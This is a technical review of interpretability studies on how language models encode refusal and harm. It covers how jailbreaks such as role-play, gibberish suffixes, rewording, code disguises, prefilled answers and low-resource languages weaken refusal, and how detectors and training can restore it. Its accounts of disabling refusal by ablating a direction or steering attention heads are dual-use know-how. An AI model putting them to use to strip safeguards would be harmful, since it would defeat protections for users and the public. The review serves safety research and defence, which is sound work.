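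At these strengths the model refuses almost everything, so differences between the directions would be hard to see. The researchers also tried weaker settings and report the same trade-off, with some of the non-safety directions taking effect more gradually. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on Qwen and left its refusal rates at about 50%.

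Removing the directions produced larger differences. The table gives the share of refusals that stopped when Joad and colleagues removed each direction, measured on refused requests from a shared test pool.

| Model | One category's direction, range | One category's direction, median | Direction from all categories mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9–73.5% | 6.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1–39.1% | 19.5% | 69.5% |
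| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0–14.1% | 1.3% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction may have worked so much better because combining categories mostly cancels what is specific to each one. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of two equally large parts, one shared by every category and one its own, with all the parts perpendicular to one another. Any two categories' directions then have a similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range found in Gemma. Removing one category's direction takes away only half of the signal along the shared direction, while removing the average of all eleven takes away 92%. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from several datasets, so their averages may have isolated a shared part in the same way.

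The paper is not entirely consistent about the effect of removing the direction for core safety refusals. It says that refusals collapsed on two safety datasets, but removing it stopped only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals in the shared pool.

Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues also found a small core of features active in many kinds of refusal, along with many others specific to one subject or style. This fits a shared signal with several sources. They cite work by Prakash and others on features that stay dormant until earlier refusal features are suppressed. Such features would be a real backup for refusal.

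### What feeds the direction

If many cues feed into one final signal, researchers should be able to trace that signal back to the cues. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short study of Gemma 2 2B, did this for three harmless requests: how to hug someone, how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and how to get a client to pay for a service. For each request, the researchers calculated the gradient of the reading along the refusal direction with respect to activations at an earlier layer, to find which earlier features would raise the reading most.

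Many of the top features were recognisable concepts related to the request. They included sexual content and domination for the hugging request, infectious disease for the experiment, and scams and deceit for the payment. The features that would lower the reading most for the hugging request included greetings and social gestures. The model had answered all three requests, but when the researchers strengthened one of the top features while the model processed the request, it refused and usually gave a matching reason, such as the danger of an unknown pathogen.

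These features represent meanings more than exact words, so they are less superficial than the cues the first view emphasises. They can still cause mistaken refusals, since a question about bacteria is not usually a threat. The study did not test whether rewording a harmful request would switch them off. It covers only three requests, which the researchers wrote themselves to be close to the border of refusal. One commenter adds that the refusal may be determined first and the reason made up afterwards, so the matching explanations are weaker evidence than the gradients.

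Another forum post from 2026 argues that the direction tracks grammar more than danger. It used 20 sets of four sentences that separately varied whether the subject was harmful and whether the sentence was an instruction or a statement of fact. Across nine models, the type of sentence explained much more of the variation in readings along the direction (average effect size 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the subject did (0.08).

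This result is a good reason to control for sentence type, but it may concern a different direction from the one that controls refusal. The post calculated its direction from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", and did not check whether removing that direction stops refusals. Some of its nine models were also base models, which rarely refuse. Arditi and colleagues used harmful and harmless requests, most of which are instructions, so sentence type could hardly have produced the difference between their averages. The same result for the direction that controls refusal would be excellent evidence for the first view, because an attacker can turn an instruction into a statement without changing what it is about.

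*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether refusal draws on a model's wider moral knowledge. The main experiment swapped parts of OLMo 3's activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Swapping more kinds of moral content changed the model's moral judgements more, but it changed refusals hardly more than swapping a single harm direction did. In another test, removing the refusal direction stopped all refusals and barely affected moral judgement. Refusal in this model seems to use a narrow signal, even though the model represents other relevant information.

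Other models behaved differently. Refusal in Llama 3.1 8B responded to broad moral content. In GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, refusal responded to harm, but the written reasoning could also cause or prevent a refusal. Most of the evidence for a single direction comes from models that answer without reasoning first, so it may not apply to today's reasoning models.

### Do most attacks suppress the direction?

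Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, claim that most existing jailbreaks work by suppressing the direction that controls refusal in laboratory experiments. They applied four kinds of attack to 400 harmful requests in three models: a gradient search for meaningless text, rewording by another language model, an evolutionary search, and templates written by people. For the attacks that succeeded, they calculated how the average activation changed from the original request to the attacked version. For all four kinds of attack, the change pointed away from the refusal direction much more than chance would explain.

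Chance is a low bar here, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.016. Their second test is more convincing. They ran the successful attacks again while holding the reading at its average for the original harmful requests, h:

x′ = x − (d̂ · x) d̂ + h d̂

In the earlier two-number example, h is 6.4. If an attack had lowered the reading from 7 to 2, this step would raise it to 6.4. Resetting the reading in this way made all four attacks much less successful, and the researchers saw no loss in the quality of the models' writing. The reset should have made little difference if the attacks had left the reading unchanged.

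Other studies support this. Arditi and colleagues found that one string of meaningless text strongly suppressed the refusal direction in a small Qwen model, while random text of the same length did not. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that features linked to refusal became much less active in successful jailbreaks. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that a correction calculated from one type of jailbreak also stopped other types, and suggests that these types share a mechanism.

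Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of attacks in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* and reached a different conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, reporting 10,800 attempts in total, and recorded which ones succeeded against five open models. They then trained probes to predict success from the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. Some probes were linear, meaning they read a single direction, while others could use more complicated patterns.

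On attack methods that were in the training data, the best probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on the missing method. In four of the models, average accuracy was at most 64% for every type of probe, and often no better than guessing. In the fifth, Ministral 8B, which had no safety fine-tuning, the averages were between 74% and 79%. They concluded that different kinds of jailbreak exploit different features of the request.

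They also used the probes to change the models' behaviour. On 100 plain harmful requests, the models complied 21.0% of the time without intervention. Corrections based on linear probes lowered this to 15.2%, and those based on one type of non-linear probe lowered it to 4.8%. A single direction evidently did not capture everything in the request that affected compliance.

Poor transfer between attack methods is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than it may seem. If some methods in the training data usually succeed and others usually fail, a probe can score well by detecting which method was used. It will then do badly on a new method, even if every successful attack suppresses the same direction. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

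The opposing claim also has a gap. Any successful attack has to change the model's decision to refuse, and the refusal direction is close to that decision. We should therefore expect a lower reading along that direction after a successful attack, whether it disguised the harm, changed the model's persona or distracted it with meaningless text. Yu and colleagues show that many attacks lead to a similar internal state. Kirch and colleagues' results suggest that the attacks reach it from different starting points, and both findings could be right.

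Some attacks don't fit even this compromise. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found that all the attacks it studied weakened refusal signals overall, but by different amounts, and two of them strengthened refusal in one of the components it examined. *HARC* (2026) reports that an attack based on repeated rewording succeeded even though the refusal direction was active while the model read the request. This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, whose four attacks included one of the same kind. The studies may disagree because they defined the direction differently. *HARC* separates refusal from harmfulness, while a direction computed from the difference between harmful and harmless requests mixes the two.

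A better test would compare successful and failed attempts within each attack method. If the successes had a lower reading for all 35 methods, suppression would look like a general mechanism, and recognising the method could not explain the result.

### From surgery to rewording

Even if one direction controlled every refusal, that would not make refusals brittle in the sense of the vision account. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function of the input, and call it non-robust if an allowed change to the input can reverse it. The refusal direction is a list of numbers inside the model, but the reading along it depends on the request, so their broad definition would count the reading as a feature. That feature is robust if the reading still tends to favour the right response after the worst rewording that keeps the request's meaning. The removal test does not test this, because it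 changes the activation and leaves the request as it was.

If a single internal direction controls refusal, then refusal is easy to disable by removing that direction. This doesn't show whether the model also refuses harmless requests or misses some harmful ones, because those errors depend on how it recognizes harmful requests.

The same point applies to image classifiers. A typical classifier chooses between panda and gibbon by calculating a score for each from its final activation h. The difference between the scores is

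(w_panda − w_gibbon) · h + constant

Here w_panda and w_gibbon are the weights for the two classes. If we remove the direction w_panda − w_gibbon from h, the difference between their scores is the same for every picture, and the classifier can no longer tell the two animals apart. This remains true after adversarial training, and would be true even if the classifier resisted every allowed change to its pictures.

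The finding about refusal is less automatic than it would be for an image classifier, because the chosen directions come from earlier in the model and affect a whole written answer instead of one label. It shows that the model is organised so that many kinds of harmful request feed into a compact signal. The model could calculate that signal from superficial cues or from a sound understanding of the request.

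*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to distinguish the two kinds of fragility. It compares three versions of Llama 2 7B: the ordinary chat model, one trained to withstand disturbances to the numbers that represent its input tokens, and one trained to withstand disturbances to activations deeper in the model. The last kind of training concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer dimensions, with two accounting for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the ordinary model.

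With its own refusal direction removed, the ordinary model still refused 20.4% of requests, compared with 38.1% for the model trained on disturbed inputs and 16.9% for the model trained on disturbed internal activations. The gap between 16.9% and 20.4% is within the margin of error, so training for robustness can leave refusal about as easy to remove, or make it harder. The study shows only that such training can produce a more concentrated refusal signal. It did not test whether any of the models resisted jailbreaks better.

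Internal fragility still matters in practice for open models, because anyone with the weights can alter the activations. People using a chat service can change only the text they send.

To connect the refusal direction with brittleness, researchers would have to reword harmful requests, have people confirm that the meaning is unchanged, and record how much the reading along that direction changes. Yu and colleagues measured how attacks change it, but they selected attacks that had already succeeded, so the reading was likely to drop. The multiple-choice experiment by Epifantsev and colleagues comes closer to this test. Asking Llama for only a letter lowered its similarity to the refusal direction without changing the subject of the question, though it may also have changed what the right response was.

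### What each view can claim

The upstream features and the core shared across eleven categories fit well with the first view's prediction that many cues might feed into one final direction, but they do not show that the cues are brittle. For that, supporters have to rely on cases where changing the format or wording changes the reading, and few of these studies looked for such cases.

The second view gets some support from where researchers usually find the direction, at the end of the request, just before the answer begins. Reblitz-Richardson also found that safety training built most of it. In OLMo 3, the similarity between the final refusal direction and its nearest equivalent in the base model was only 0.155. Shallow training might produce a new signal that acts mainly where the answer starts. However, the removal test removes the direction at every token of the request and the answer,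 so it does not show that the direction matters only at the start.

The third view gets some support from directions that are perpendicular in one layer but affect each other in later ones, although ordinary computation could cause this without superposition. Reblitz-Richardson's measurements also complicate the view, because activations in OLMo 3 varied far less along the refusal direction than along most others, so ordinary features seem to disturb it little. If attacks work by interfering with this direction, they must either use unusual inputs or need only a small disturbance.

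The variety of attacks is the most useful evidence for the fourth view. We would expect poor transfer between methods if jailbreaks exploit different gaps and conflicts in training, and a model whose reasoning can lead it to refuse or comply appears to have competing aims. But if a brittle model relied on many separate cues, different attacks could also exploit different cues.

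## Does the model still recognise harm when refusal fails?

When an attack makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon, the activation that decides the label has shifted to indicate a gibbon, so the classifier has miscategorised the image. A jailbroken chat model could instead categorise a request correctly and fail at a later step, which a classifier that only outputs a label doesn't have. This would be the case if the model's activations still marked the request as harmful while it wrote the answer.

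The strongest version of the first view holds that a model has only surface cues for judging harm. If so, a successful jailbreak must weaken the harm signal. Weaker versions of that view, and the other three views, allow the signal to survive.

Models seem to represent harm before safety training. Reblitz-Richardson used probes to detect moral content at 25 stages of OLMo 3's training, from early text prediction to the later safety stages, and the probes were 100% accurate at every stage. This result doesn't show what happens to that knowledge during a jailbreak.

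### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens at the template markers between the user's last word and the model's answer. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without these markers, which suggested that the decision to refuse often forms there.

Zhao and colleagues therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last marker, using Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. At each position, they computed one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then examined the model's mistakes on requests without jailbreaks. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the refused harmful average at the end of the request, but closer to the answered harmless average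 at the last marker. Harmless requests that it refused showed the opposite pattern. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, and at the last marker they grouped by whether the model refused.

This gives a harmfulness direction:

harmfulness direction = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests), at the last token of the request

The refusal direction is the equivalent difference at the last marker. Zhao and colleagues found that the similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. They also tried neighbouring tokens, but both types of mistake grouped by harm in every model only at the last token of the request. A study that looks for harm at the last marker may therefore be measuring the decision to refuse.

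### Steering the model's judgement

The forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises another possible explanation for the grouping at the last marker. The model might still be judging harm there, but wrongly, and its refusals would follow from that judgement.

Adding either direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from refusals alone what the directions represent. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". These were the typical answers:

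| Request | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer both ways, which is good evidence that it affects the model's judgement of harm. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the harmless requests that this direction generally leaves the judgement unchanged. But adding it changed the answer on harmful requests to "No". Taken literally, that would mean the model considered them harmless. More likely, adding the direction raises the probability of words like "No" whatever the question.

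A commenter on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* made the related point that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may directly promote words that express refusal. The experiment shows that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, but not that adding the refusal direction leaves the judgement of harm intact.

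### The two signals under jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbreak prompts by whether their activations were closer to the average for harmful or harmless requests, and scored refusal in a similar way. The jailbreaks used meaningless text, persuasion or ready-made templates. The refusal score was negative overall, meaning the activations resembled those of requests the model answers. The harmfulness score stayed high for some jailbreaks but not all.

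The researchers used the harmfulness score as a detector called Latent Guard. It flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. So the score still indicated harm in most of these attacks, but a quarter of the prompts scored as harmless. The score also changed little after they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, even though this reversed the models' behaviour.

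These scores come from observing successful jailbreaks, without intervening on the model. They show that a model can answer while its activations still resemble those for harmful requests, but not why that resemblance does not lead to a refusal.

### Harm features that feed refusal features

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (May 2025) tested whether harm signals normally lead to refusal. For each of seven categories of harmful request, the researchers looked for features that affected refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They classed features that appeared in every category as refusal features, and those that appeared in only some as harm features.

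Suppressing the harm features reduced activity in the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of features 100 times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Suppressing the harm features also lowered the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, much more than suppressing the random features did. These results come from an intervention, so they support a causal chain from harm features to refusal features. However, the search considered only features close to the refusal direction, so the "harm features" may not include every feature that represents harm.

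The researchers then studied harmful requests reworded to look harmless. They had GPT-4o turn each one back into an openly harmful request, kept the cases where the model under study refused that version, and compared the model's activations on the two versions.

| Model | Result of the disguised request | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Jailbreak succeeded | 73% | 49% |
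| Gemma 2 2B | Jailbreak failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreak succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreak failed | 10% | 5% |

Successful attacks weakened the refusal features in both Llama and Gemma. They also weakened the harm features in Gemma, but mostly left them unchanged in Llama. Most of the large fall in Gemma's harm features came from the final template markers, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations follow refusal more than harm, so the fall may partly reflect the decision to comply. Still, these results do not support a general claim that jailbreaks leave recognition of harm intact.

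The researchers also added readable framing words, such as "fictional", after otherwise unchanged requests. In one Gemma example, such a word sharply weakened the refusal features, and suppressing the harm features as well then had much less additional effect. The framing may have blocked the influence of the harm features, or the refusal features may already have been too weak to drop much further.

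### How role-play weakens refusal

Role-play lets researchers study this step closely, because the harmful request can stay in plain words inside the story. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) tested four role-play settings on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one with the same topic and form, and measured the average difference between the two with and without role-play.

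If r is the difference without role-play and δ the difference with it, the share that remains is

share remaining = (δ · r) / (r · r)

Suppose r is (3, 4) and role-play changes the difference to (1, 0.5). The share remaining is then (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / (3² + 4²), or 0.2. A value near 1 means the difference along its original direction is about as strong as before.

The average refusal rate was between 41.0% and 99.4%, depending on the model and test set, and role-play reduced it to at most 10.4%. In three of the models, the researchers could compare requests where role-play stopped the refusal with requests the model still refused. On one test set, when role-play had stopped the refusal, 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference remained at the request in later layers. At the markers that introduce the answer, only 0.09 to 0.14 remained, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 when the model still refused.

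The values 0.8 and 0.1 are not directly comparable. The harmful and harmless requests contain different words, so the activations at those words will differ even if the model makes no judgement about harm. The markers are identical in both prompts, so any difference there has to come from earlier tokens. The measurement at the request shows that the model still represents the harmful content, but it is weaker evidence that the model still judges that content harmful.

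The role-play prompts for Llama and Qwen also differed from the plain requests in that they lacked a short default instruction. Gemma had no such instruction in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the missing instruction cannot explain the result in every model.

Chowdhury and colleagues then changed the activations at the answer-start markers. Adding back the difference that role-play had removed raised refusal to 100% in some settings, and removing the corresponding signal from plain requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. These tests used the same requests that had supplied the directions being added or removed. Later tests used new requests and targeted attention heads, many of which work in parallel in each attention step. The researchers replaced the output of three heads in Llama with the output those heads gave when the prompt had no scenario. This lowered the share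 of harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points, while replacing the output of random groups of heads did not have a comparable effect.

So role-play changes activations near the start of the answer, and those changes help cause the compliance. The interventions do not show that the changes specifically cut a link from harm to refusal. Shifting the activations to counteract the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. At those strengths, the shift seems to make the model more likely to refuse in general.

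### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that keep responding

Some attention heads seem to lose their usual response to harmful requests during an attack, while others keep it. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured how much each head in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B contributed to the refusal direction. They needed pairs in which the model refused a request but answered an attacked version of it. Of about 10,000 attacked prompts, only 378 met this condition for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

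About 20 heads in each model, mostly in the earliest layers, responded to plain harmful requests but much less to successful attacks. Another 17 heads in Llama 3 and 19 in Llama 2, mostly in middle layers, responded more strongly under attack. To test the first group, Yin and colleagues pushed the heads' outputs away from refusal on plain harmful requests. Changing just eight of these heads raised the share of harmful answers from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. When they changed about 20 random heads instead, the shares were only 4.0% and 10.2%.

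Suppressing a few attention heads can therefore stop refusals without changing the rest of the model. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that real attacks work only this way.

The evidence that recognition survives is weaker. Under attack, average activity in the middle layers was 44% lower than for plain harmful requests in Llama 2 and 28% lower in Llama 3. Removing the heads that had kept responding lowered it by a further 18% and 14%, respectively. These heads contribute to the remaining signal, but the attack had already reduced it substantially.

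It is also uncertain what the remaining signal represents. Yin and colleagues worked out which tokens each head was responding to. The heads that kept responding did so strongly to the text the attacker had added, but they responded to the harmful request much as the suppressed heads did. These heads might have learned that jailbreak templates are suspicious, which would still be useful for detection, without recognising that the underlying request is harmful.

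### Finding jailbreaks by the signals they leave

If an attack removes refusal only at the end of the prompt, a detector could look for signs of refusal earlier in the prompt. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) began by locating those signs. They wrote 40 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that differed in a key word or phrase. They then copied activations from the harmful request into the model as it processed the harmless one, to see which activations would cause a refusal.

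Apart from the harmful word itself, the most effective place was just after it, in the middle layers. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly returned at the last one. These activations are enough to cause a refusal, but the experiment does not show that ordinary refusals need them.

Hu and colleagues trained a detector to find local patterns across layers and tokens. They trained it on about 5,500 ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, after filtering out known jailbreaks. The table compares this detector with a simple probe, each set to wrongly flag 10% of harmless requests from XSTest.

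| Model | Attack | New detector | Simple probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Meaningless text | 88.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Readable disguise | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Meaningless text | 96.5% | 71.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Readable disguise | 98.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meaningless text | 85.4% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Readable disguise | 100.0% | 98.8% |

When meaningless text is added after the request, earlier signals are guaranteed to survive, because activations cannot depend on later tokens. The results for readable disguises are more informative, but the false-alarm rate was measured on plain questions. A detector could also do well by reacting to the style of the disguise. Putting harmless requests in the same disguises would test for this.

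Hu and colleagues also let an attacker search for text that would evade the detector. The detector still caught 84.3% of the attempts, and many of the prompts that escaped had lost their harmful meaning. The detector can fail on encoded text that the model cannot decode, because the model then does not represent the harmful meaning.

An attacker can also supply the opening words of an answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that this reduced refusals by Qwen2.5 1.5B from 100% to 3%. The harm probe's average score was 0.975 for the requests the model now answered and 0.055 for harmless ones. The same one-way flow of information meant that the attack could not have lowered the score, as Kwon points out, because the probe reads the prompt before the answer begins.

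Kwon therefore tested whether the signal could still influence the answer. Adding the harm direction to the activations while the model answered brought back 48% of refusals in one setting, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. In a test on new requests, the figures were 42% and 13%. The harm signal can still affect refusal at this stage, but restoring it brought back fewer than half of the refusals in both tests.

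### Attacks that change the harm signal

The most direct evidence against a single explanation comes from *HARC*, a July 2026 study. *HARC* measured harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B during three kinds of successful jailbreak. It took the two directions from the positions that Zhao and colleagues used.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
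|---|---|---|
| Persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Repeated rewriting | Reversed | Active |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Only the persona attack fits the simple explanation that the model recognises harm but does not refuse. Requests disguised as code looked much like harmless ones on both measures. Rewriting requests moved the harm signal to the harmless side, as one would expect if the new wording had led the model to mistake them for harmless ones.

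The lower harm signal in the rewriting result could also be correct, because a program that keeps rewording a request may end up with one that is less harmful. To check this, people would have to judge whether the successful versions were still requests for the same thing.

The results also depend on the layer measured. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and separated most in later layers, and the results above come from layer 27. The researchers projected recorded activations onto these directions but didn't intervene to show that each pattern caused its attack to succeed. For instance, rewriting succeeded even though the refusal signal was active, which is odd. An intervention could show whether that signal still had any influence so late in the model.

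Once the models began to answer, their activations under persona and rewriting attacks resembled those for other harmful answers. The signal was weaker under the code attack but still distinct from that for harmless answers. A harmful answer can supply information that the prompt did not, as with the reinserted markers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Unusual languages produce a similar mixture of failures. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models in 18 languages, grouped by how much training text is available. For plain translations, probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests well in all but the languages with the least text, even in languages such as Swahili, where the models often failed to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' accuracy was close to chance in later layers.

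Writing a language in an unfamiliar script could have a stronger effect. When Ifebi and colleagues wrote Korean or Hindi in Latin letters, Llama refused only 1% of harmful requests. They attribute this to a collapse of the harm signal, but think that the signal for Swahili exists and does not move the activation far enough along the refusal direction.

The distinction is plausible, but they trained a separate probe for each language. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but it may be in a form that the model's refusal mechanism cannot use. They also read the activations at the end of the prompt, where the signals for refusal and harm may be mixed. Finally, they counted any coherent answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack.

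### Tying harm to refusal in training

If jailbreaks exploit a gap between the two signals, closing the gap should help. The researchers behind *HARC* tried this by fine-tuning models so that harmful requests activate both directions. For each harmful request they used the loss

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

Here p_harm and p_refusal measure how similar the activations are to the harm and refusal directions, and m is the level they should reach. If m = 0.5, p_harm = 0.6 and p_refusal = 0.1, the harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so training mainly strengthens the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive similarity to either direction.

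They applied the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in the two to four layers where the directions were most separate. They also trained the model to write refusals and penalised changes to its answers to harmless requests. No term in the loss makes one signal depend on the other, so any link between them forms indirectly. After training, the directions were more closely aligned in the treated layers and in later ones.

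The table shows how often attacks succeeded, and how often the model refused harmless requests from XSTest. Plain refusal training used the same data.

| Model and training | Repeated rewriting | Persuasion | Fictional scenario | Disguised as code | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain refusal training | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
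| Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 74.8% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, plain refusal training | 15.7% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, *HARC* | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

The method made three of the four attacks much less successful without making the models refuse more of these harmless requests. It had much less effect on requests disguised as code, where the original models showed almost no harm signal to strengthen. This supports the researchers' account of how the attacks differ.

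Plain refusal training reduced the rewriting attack's success about as much in both models, so that improvement did not require the new loss. The new method's lower over-refusal could come partly from its penalty for changing harmless answers, which plain training lacked. Training on the prompt alone or the answer alone also gave similar average protection, although the version that protected best varied by attack.

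Someone with access to the weights could undo the protection by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. The researchers did not test attacks designed to evade the method. An obvious one would be to look for disguises that keep the harm signal low.

### The limits of probes

A probe trained on openly harmful requests may learn the style of its training set. Kwon's probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests from that set, but only 0.49 to differently worded harmful requests from XSTest. Harmless requests that sound dangerous scored 0.21, so the probe was not responding only to alarming words. But when Kwon added harmful requests from other sources to the training data, the probe marked 64% of these harmless requests as harmful, up from 12%. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* also warns that a direction can score well on familiar data by tracking vocabulary or structure.

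In another example, from the study with sparse autoencoders, an ordinary probe trained on Llama's activations labelled 97% of successful disguised requests as harmful, but a random control labelled 99% of them harmful. The probe's high rate is therefore not strong evidence that Llama still recognised the harm. The probe might have detected harm, or it might have labelled almost anything unfamiliar as harmful.

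Even an accurate probe may read information that the model doesn't use for refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in one multilingual model, a harm direction added in a middle layer faded before reaching the output. In Zhao and colleagues' models, by contrast, adding the harmfulness direction caused refusals.

When a panda image is altered so that a classifier outputs "gibbon", it still contains nearly all of its original visible content, so a separate probe might be able to read "panda" from an early layer. Detecting somewhere inside a jailbroken model that a request is harmful is therefore not enough to show that the model failed differently from the image classifier. The detected signal must also be one that would normally lead to refusal.

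Interventions by Zhao and colleagues, Kwon and the sparse-autoencoder researchers show that harm signals can lead to refusal. Almost all the evidence that those signals survive jailbreaks, including all the detector results, comes from measurements rather than interventions. A stronger test would find a harm signal that survives a successful jailbreak, restore its influence on refusal without making the model more likely to refuse in general, and check that the model still answers harmless requests in the same disguise.

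### Misperception or a broken link?

With those limits in mind, the evidence points to different failures for different kinds of jailbreak.

| Kind of jailbreak | More likely failure | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | Broken link | The prompt's harm signal could not have changed |
| Meaningless text after the request | Broken link | Signals within the request could not have changed, but later ones could |
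| Role-play and personas | Broken link | Surviving signals may partly reflect the words of the request |
| Rewriting and persuasion | Either, depending on the model and prompt | The new request may really be less harmful |
| Request disguised as code | Misperception | The evidence comes from projections in two models |
| Languages with a moderate amount of training text | Broken link | Each language had its own probe |
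| Languages with very little training text, or unfamiliar scripts | Misperception | The model may not have understood the request |

Role-play is the clearest problem for the strongest version of the first view. The harmful words remain in the prompt and the model still represents them, but they have less effect at the point where the answer begins. This fits both competing aims and a weaker version of the first view, in which refusal depends on cues that the story changes. Measuring the harm signal cannot distinguish these explanations, because the signal could remain under either.

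When a request is disguised in code or written in an unfamiliar script, the failure looks more like an image classifier labelling a panda as a gibbon, since the model seems to put the request in the wrong category. The cause still need not be a brittle feature. As the idea of mismatched generalisation suggests, safety training may never have included requests in that form. Strengthening the link between harm and refusal would then do little until the model could recognise the harm.

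## Do transfer and robust training work out as in vision?

The brittle-features account of image classifiers makes two predictions that researchers can test without looking inside a model. Attacks should transfer between models, because models trained on similar data learn the same brittle features. Training on worst-case inputs should make a model more robust but somewhat worse at its ordinary task. Both predictions hold fairly well for image classifiers, with exceptions such as the adversarial examples that Nakkiran designed not to transfer. For chat models, jailbreaks written as text often transfer, but jailbreaks hidden in images mostly don't. Robust training has reduced chat models' ordinary performance less than one might expect, though the attacks used to test it are also weaker.

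### Similar models share jailbreaks

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting inputs. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as its average score there, and counted it as a success if its best answer scored at least 0.5.

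To measure how alike two models were, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activation at the last token, four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model:

similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) ÷ (neighbour pairs found in either model)

If two models have 60 of each prompt's 100 neighbours in common, their similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5.

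Angell and colleagues calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target), for all 380 ordered pairs of the 20 models. Their score is the chance that a jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

No two models that represented harmless prompts very similarly had a low transfer score, though some pairs that represented them differently had high scores. The score followed similarity more closely among models with at least 14 billion parameters. When Angell and colleagues trained models to imitate other models' answers to harmless requests, the models became more alike and jailbreaks transferred better between them.

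### Shared features or shared flaws?

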